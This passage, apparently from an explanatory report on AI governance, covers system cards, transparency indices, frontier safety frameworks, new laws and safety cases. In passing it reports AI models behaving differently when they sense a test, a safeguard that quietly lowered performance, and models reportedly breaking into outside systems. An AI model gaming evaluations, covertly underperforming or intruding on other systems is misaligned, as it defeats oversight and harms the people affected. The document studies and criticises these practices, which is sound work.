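| Length | About one page | Hundreds of pages is normal for this series; the June 2026 card had 319 |
| Tests reported | How well the program separates toxic from harmless comments that mention particular groups | Biological threats, cyberattacks, prompt injection, influence campaigns, behaviour as an agent, awareness of being tested, the model's own welfare |
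| Outside testing | None | A report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluation group |

The June page count of 319 comes from *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, in the archive of the software company Bike4Mind. Few customers will read a card that long. The short card compared two versions of the program side by side, which most long cards no longer do. Readers could easily see that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and that the fifth did much better.

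Readers of a recent card often need to consult earlier ones too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* covers GPT-5.2 and states that the model's safeguards are largely the same as those described in two earlier cards. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the document for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Relying on earlier cards avoids repetition, but readers have to work out which of the old results still apply.

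The company also still decides whether to allow outside testing. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing before a release for the first time.

### Late and missing cards

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. Several releases since then have tested that promise:

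- Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that it still had no card. When Google published one, the governance specialist Kevin Bankston called it "meager", according to Fortune, because it lacked important safety results.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card and said none was needed, because the model was not at the frontier.
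- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. It published one in August.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a card for Thinking only. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, and that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked safety cards since at least o3-pro.

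The Pro case is the most worrying of the four. Pro versions spend more computation on each answer, so tests of the ordinary version may underestimate what they can do. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately without publishing a card, but customers and outside researchers had no way to tell.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have scored developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators since 2023, such as whether a company states how much computing power it used for training. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses. The latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describes all three rounds:

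| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest |

The rise and fall in the averages partly reflects changes in how companies were scored and which companies were included. In 2024, companies could earn points for information they first disclosed in their reports to the researchers, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the researchers replaced many indicators, made others harder to satisfy, and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

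Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI noted that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stricter questions alone seem unlikely to explain so large a drop. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025.

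The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. IBM got the highest score, 95, but it sells mainly to businesses, which can insist on documentation before they buy. Wan and colleagues found that companies that sell mostly to businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. Similarly, firms adopted Cyber Essentials largely because buyers asked for it.

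### What STREAM found missing

A company can score well for publishing test results even if nobody can interpret them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and charities. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, in six groups. It covers only how well a company reports a test, not the quality of the test itself. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation.

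In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were not neutral judges, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing.

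| Group of criteria | What a report should include | What the three reports lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger being tested and a sample question | No report had a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, and how they were marked | OpenAI did not explain how its choice of format affected a virology test |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and attempts used to get the model's best performance | No report gave full details |
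| Performance | Average scores with their uncertainty | Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Baseline | Scores of human experts, or another comparison | Google compared its model only with its earlier models |
| Interpretation | A conclusion, and the results that would overturn it | No report stated concretely what would prove its conclusion wrong |

Seven of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison were missing from every report. For any single test, Google's report met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23, even counting partial credit.

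The virology test shows why such details matter. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format that required both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement, so a reader of OpenAI's results could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no more dangerous. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, but few readers could have interpreted the result correctly because SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

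In Google's case, Reed and colleagues added the human scores themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, a much more alarming result than a modest gain over earlier Gemini models. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

Other companies reported less. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer whose card mentioned expert-designed tests for such weapons but gave no numerical results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposed linking each published score to a record of how the developer ran the test, with different views for different readers.

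### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, much like a short datasheet.

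The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data for new general-purpose models. Developers must keep more detailed technical documentation, which the public doesn't see. They give it to regulators on request and give part of it to companies that build on the model.

These laws make it harder to release a major model with no documentation. They do much less to ensure its quality, because SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how much detail a summary needs. A company could comply and still leave out most of what STREAM recommends. It is also unclear whether a version like GPT-5.4 Pro counts as a new model or as the old one with more computing time.

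### Can readers use what they learn?

Critics of disclosure argue that it changes little when readers can't check the information or act on it. Much of the evidence so far supports them. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with 33 private questions on biological weapons, which outsiders couldn't examine. Comparing companies is also hard because, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, they choose different tests and, even when they report the same one, may use different versions, tools or settings. And a person whose employer has already bought an AI assistant can't switch to another because of something in its system card.

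Food labels give some reason to hope that disclosure can improve products. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies and found that labelling reduced the trans fat in products by about 64%, a bigger change than any they found in shoppers' diets. Manufacturers seem to have changed their recipes rather than print an embarrassing number. But a false food label is risky because any laboratory can buy the food and test it, whereas few outsiders can repeat the tests in a system card.

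Cards are most useful to readers with a specific decision to make. In November 2026, OpenAI published a card with test results for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety teams now have the information they need to use such a program effectively. Platforms had relied on a handful of programs whose makers published almost nothing about them. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so a platform can't easily assemble its own test set, and the developer's figures may be the best it can get. The article predicts a benefit but doesn't measure it, and was co-written by Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the model card proposal.

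Detailed cards also let outsiders question a company's reasoning. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) used these figures to point out a serious omission: Anthropic barely estimated whether the model behaved better or worse when it noticed a test, or by how much. Cheema could make this criticism only because Anthropic published the figures, but can't produce the missing estimate without the transcripts and can only ask Anthropic for it.

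The closest thing to a case where a card led to a change involves a safeguard in Anthropic's June 2026 models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) originally described a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, criticised this. The card has a changelog dated two days after release, and in the revised text, requests that trigger the safeguard go to a different model instead. Public criticism may have prompted the change, but the changelog doesn't establish that.

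Companies have an incentive not to publish unflattering results, because those results give critics something to quote, whereas publishing nothing brings only one round of bad press. Better templates can't fix this, but a legal duty to report the same results could, and so could buyers who refuse to purchase undocumented models. Independent reviewers also need to see more than the public does. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from its published risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

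## What do frontier safety frameworks commit companies to?

A company writes a frontier safety framework in advance, to say what it will do if tests of a model reveal a serious danger. It writes a system card after it has tested the model.

Most companies with a framework commit to testing their models for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and to strengthening their safeguards before releasing a model that poses one. Their own managers usually decide whether the danger is present and whether the safeguards are good enough. Four of the largest developers have weakened earlier promises to stop work. Governments have begun to require frameworks by law, but each company still mostly writes its own rules.

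### From one policy to twelve

The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year. Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at Level 2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at Level 3 and need stronger protection. Anthropic would pause if its models improved faster than it could put that protection in place.

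OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A few days later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined afterwards. They agreed to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, and counts how many of them included each of nine elements:

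| Element | Companies (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's files against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out the model's full abilities | 7 |

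These counts show how many companies cover each subject, not how firmly they commit to it. All twelve companies say how they may change their policy, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model. The last row is the most worrying, because a company that underestimates a model's abilities won't notice when the model crosses a threshold.

The companies also cover different risks. Most check whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, covers malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code instead.

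### How the conditional rule works

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, set out what a complete rule would contain. The company needs two measurements. A key risk indicator stands in for how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator stands in for how well the safeguards work. Each has its own threshold:

If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its threshold too. Otherwise, development or release stops.

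Suppose a company tests whether people with no laboratory training can plan the steps for growing a harmless virus with the model's help. Its risk threshold is a 20% success rate. To measure its safeguards, the company pays skilled testers to try to get forbidden answers out of the model, and its control threshold is that the safeguards hold for 500 hours. If 25% of the novices succeed, the company can release the model if the safeguards last 600 hours, but not if they last only 50.

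The 500-hour threshold still needs a justification. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then show by modelling that the pair of thresholds keeps the risk below that limit, with a margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The engineers of the chemical tank worked in this order, but AI companies mostly skip the first step. When a company names its safeguards but no limit, outsiders can't tell how much risk it has accepted.

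### A rule from OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how this works in practice. OpenAI has published further rules since version 2 came out in April 2025, but the text that METR reproduces from that version has a clear conditional structure. It sets two levels for each danger, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, the rule comes down to four decisions:

| Decision | OpenAI's key words | What OpenAI has to judge |
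|---|---|---|
| Is the model at the High level? | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | How much help is meaningful, and which tests would show it |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | "robust and effective safeguards" | How long they must hold, and against whom |
| Can the release go ahead? | Only when the risks are "sufficiently minimized" | How much risk may remain |
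| Does the model need safeguards even before release? | Only at the Critical level, such as help for an expert with a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Whether a threat is new, and how dangerous it would be |

Parts of the rule are firm. OpenAI says it does not release a High model until it has dealt with the risk. It also measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, so it can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that last year's models were nearly as helpful. Most of OpenAI's discretion comes from the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently", which the rule doesn't quantify.

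OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence. The company also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a High model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

A vague rule can still influence a company. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had applied its Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. These are probably the best examples of frameworks changing what companies did. Both companies accepted extra cost and some refusals of harmless questions before anyone had proved that either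 model had crossed a threshold. Nobody knows what they would have done without a written rule, but the rule at least required them to decide before launch.

Anthropic also made a control threshold easier to reach just before it had to reach it. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company amended its policy so that Level 3 security no longer had to stop the most sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It recorded the change openly and may have had good reasons for it.

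### Scoring the documents

In a study revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for a subject the company didn't mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Anthropic had the highest total at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 51%.

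| Part of risk management | Median | Score from copying the best provisions | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No process for finding new kinds of danger |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 28% | No measurable limit on acceptable risk |
| Treating them | 21% | 54% | Research plans instead of safeguards against loss of control |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | No senior risk officer or internal audit |

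Companies could improve their governance immediately, because appointing a risk officer requires no new science, and banks did so long ago. For analysis, however, even the best ideas from all twelve companies combined score only 28%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do it well.

Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored above the thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August.

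These scores have serious limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored companies on documents without observing conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score low and one that breaks detailed promises would score high. They gave credit for having a threshold even if it was far too high to catch anything. They also chose the criteria, which come from an earlier paper by an overlapping group that adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No AI company had agreed to meet these criteria. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

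The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes a broader view. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety incidents, military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. They used evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, total | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Future of Life Institute, overall |
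|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework to grade. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had both promised one in Seoul.

The two assessments agree about which companies are ahead, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute grades frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and it doesn't publish each expert's grades, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed. Its most important finding, which doesn't depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

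### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

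Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. No company could achieve on its own some of the protections Anthropic had planned for later models, such as security against the best-equipped governments. Anthropic had also hoped when it wrote the first policy that governments would soon make similar rules for everyone, but most had not.

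Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair reading of the text and a good reason for outsiders to give less weight to the next promise, since many of them took the old one at face value.

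GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, cautiously supported the change in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The institute thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. Whether the change did any good would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

Others were more critical. Chris Painter of METR worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Conditions about competitors can also lower everyone's standards together. If one company relaxes its rules because a second has, and the second then relaxes its own further in response, both become less careful without breaking their policies. Several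 companies now say they would support a pause in principle. According to the institute, each offer depends on many companies in several countries stopping at the same time under rules that outsiders can verify, and no company has agreed to go first.

Anthropic replaced the old promise mainly with reporting. It publishes regular Risk Reports that assess how dangerous its models are, and outside reviewers examine the reports under some conditions. According to its change log, in April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes what had changed since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Readers can at least see that the thresholds changed, which they often couldn't in the frameworks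 that Stelling and colleagues examined.

Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals with dates. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for getting past its filters against chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, the method had to find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders Anthropic offers rewards for finding them. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and reported in October 2026 that it had finished early. Critics can check a dated goal like this much more easily than a promise of "sufficient" safeguards. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and meeting the goal does not show whether the filters are good enough.

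Nine months after dropping its promise to pause training, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November to give safety measures time to catch up. The pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to, but it doesn't cover training, and managers can end it at their own discretion.

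### From company policy to law

GovAI points out that safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, safeguards, protection against theft and internal oversight, a list much like the first column of METR's table.

| Law | Starts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Companies that sign the Code give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk |
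| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

SB 53's most important requirement is that companies comply with their own frameworks. A company that broke its framework used to risk only bad publicity, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also bans seriously misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework. A company that makes a major change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, which should make it harder to drop a threshold quietly. But a $1 million fine is small for the large developers the law covers, and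 Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

The EU's Code of Practice has more detailed requirements for frameworks. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level higher than the model has reached. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The AI Office can question that judgement, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

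New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. In both states, the final law requires companies to write a policy and follow it, instead of imposing a duty that judges could have applied to every company.

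Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published a governance framework in May 2026 to meet the new American and European requirements. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than its compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. If companies are legally bound only by the document they file for compliance, they can put their most ambitious promises in a separate document, where breaking them is unlikely to lead to a fine.

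### The White House accord

At federal level, the United States has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the administration also calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

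1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

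The accord covers the part of risk management where companies had the most room to improve. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. A company that kept all four promises would have better governance than most companies had in 2025.

But the four layers include no capability threshold or point at which a company must stop, so each company still decides what its auditors should check and how much risk is acceptable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way of enforcing it. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

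Reactions depended largely on what people compared it with. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, considered it a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Amodei signed but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

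On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing some of the second layer's work, but they could not make anyone act on what they found. The accord lets the company decide whether to give such a team that power.

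### Should companies write the rules that bind them?

The best argument for letting companies write their own rules is that they know most about their models. A legislator who had fixed a threshold in 2023 would probably have chosen the wrong test. Companies could try different thresholds and safeguards, and each one that worked made it harder for other companies to call it impractical. Without company-written rules, there may also have been no rules at all, given what happened to the stricter bills in California and New York.

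One objection to a law like SB 53 is that it rewards vagueness. Suppose one company promises in its framework not to release a model until three outside teams have each spent 200 hours failing to get past its safeguards. A second promises only "appropriate" safeguards. Both then release models after one team has spent 50 hours testing the safeguards. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they took the same risk. This gives the first company a legal reason to write a vaguer framework next year.

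There is little evidence of this yet. xAI removed its thresholds before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic said it revised its framework mainly because of competitors and the limits of testing. So far, the laws seem to have made frameworks longer but not clearly firmer. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

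The chemical industry's Responsible Care code is another reason for caution, since its members also set their own targets and cut pollution no faster than other companies. Illinois's audits will be of limited help, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can confirm that it kept a vague promise but can't make the promise more demanding. Their value will also depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, as it did in Gujarat.

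Legislators could make vague commitments less attractive to companies without setting the thresholds themselves. The EU's Code already requires risk levels to be measurable. A law could go further and require each company to publish the test it uses, the score at which it will act, how long its safeguards must hold, and who can stop a release. Companies would still choose the figures, and could choose lenient ones, but they would have to defend them in public. A regulator could also compare the figures and ask why one company tolerates ten times as much risk as another.

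The clearest case of someone stopping a frontier model in 2026 came from the US government rather than a company's framework. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security. But governments can be vague too. Outsiders can read and criticize a company's framework, whereas Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

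Some of the companies now say they shouldn't set the rules themselves. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide on rules and safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Both companies would benefit from rules that also slowed their competitors, so these proposals need the same scrutiny as any other lobbying. But they fit the reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing its promise. If no company can realistically stop alone, a government would have to write the rule about when to stop and apply it to all of them, instead of leaving it to each company's framework.

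## What does a safety case do that a fixed rule cannot?

Under a frontier safety framework, a company follows rules it wrote in advance, whereas in a safety case it has to persuade a reviewer that a particular system is safe. The reviewer can reject a system that satisfies every written rule if the argument for its safety has a flaw the rule writers didn't anticipate.

The same freedom lets a developer start from the conclusion it wants and look for support. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. AI companies have only recently begun to write safety cases. In 2026, outside reviewers agreed with one company that the risk from its models was low but did not think its argument could rule out serious problems.

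### From reactors to oil platforms

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The best-known requirement came after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. On 6 July 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The platform had a written permit system meant to prevent this, but workers habitually failed to follow it. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the government's inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

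Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, concluded in 1990 that detailed regulations encouraged operators to think about compliance instead of the dangers on their own platforms. Many of those who died had inhaled smoke in the living quarters while they waited for rescue. A fixed rule could specify how long the walls must resist fire. Regulations made in 1992 instead required each operator to show in a safety case that people would have a shelter that lasted long enough for them to escape, given where gas could leak and burn on that platform. The operator must also identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. It can't run the platform until the regulator accepts the safety case.

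The government kept some fixed rules. In 1989, it ordered operators to fit emergency valves on their pipelines. A rule like this is quicker to apply and easier to enforce when the danger is well known and the remedy is the same everywhere.

Britain's railways began using safety cases in 1994. At first, train companies submitted theirs to Railtrack, which owned the track and earned most of its income from those companies. The safety regulator took over this role from Railtrack at the end of 2000, a year after a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people.

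There is little evidence on how well safety cases work. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or explained how to write one, and hardly any tested whether they prevented accidents. Operators, equipment and inspectors all changed after Piper Alpha, so a fall in accidents would not show how much the safety cases contributed.

### A case for a translation tool

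Many engineers divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule for inferring the claim from those facts.

Suppose a clinic prints 10,000 medicine leaflets a year and wants a language model to translate them into Spanish. A pharmacist who reads Spanish will check each one. The clinic decides it can tolerate one wrong dose getting past her every 20 years.

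| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than one leaflet with a wrong dose will reach a patient every 20 years |
| Argument | This happens only if the model makes a mistake and the pharmacist misses it, so the clinic can multiply the two probabilities |
| Evidence about the model | It made no dose mistakes in 3,000 test leaflets, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence about the pharmacist | She caught all 600 mistakes that the clinic planted in a trial, so she probably misses fewer than 1 in 200 |

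"Probably" here means with 95% confidence. The sum works out exactly:

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200 = 0.05 wrong doses a year, or one in 20 years.

A reviewer could accept both test results and still reject the case. The planted mistakes were misplaced decimal points, which are easy to spot. The model might make subtler ones, such as leaving the English word "once" in a Spanish sentence, where it means "eleven". If the pharmacist overlooked half of the model's real mistakes, the limit would be far out of reach:

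10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 5 wrong doses a year.

That is 100 times what the clinic said it could tolerate. The clinic could respond by testing the pharmacist on mistakes that translation models make, or by printing every dose in numerals. A rule requiring a pharmacist to check every leaflet would have given the clinic no reason to do either, because it was already complying.

The case also depends on what the clinic counts as part of the system. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around what they are responsible for. If the clinic left the pharmacist outside the boundary, nobody would have to ask whether she had time to read 40 leaflets a day. If it drew the boundary too wide, it would have to answer for risks it couldn't control. Engineers also state the conditions in which the claim holds, so a case for adult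 patients would not cover children's doses. They usually assume that people will use the system as intended, which is much riskier to assume of a chatbot on the open internet than of a leaflet printer.

### Reusing an argument

The reasoning in the clinic's case is that two separate safeguards would both have to fail. The same reasoning would fit many other systems, so an engineer could record it as an argument pattern. Tim Kelly at the University of York developed the idea of argument patterns in the 1990s and described his under headings borrowed from the Gang of Four's software patterns. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, keeps a catalogue of argument patterns.

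In one common pattern, an engineer argues that a system is safe because its designers have dealt with each of its hazards. The pattern provides the structure of the argument, but the engineer still has to do the hard parts, which are listing the hazards, giving a reason to believe the list is complete, and providing evidence about each one. A tidy structure can also make a poor list look thorough.

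Researchers began adapting the format to advanced AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, outside measures would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since published templates and sketches that fill in some of these arguments, including one that a model is too weak to help with serious cyberattacks.

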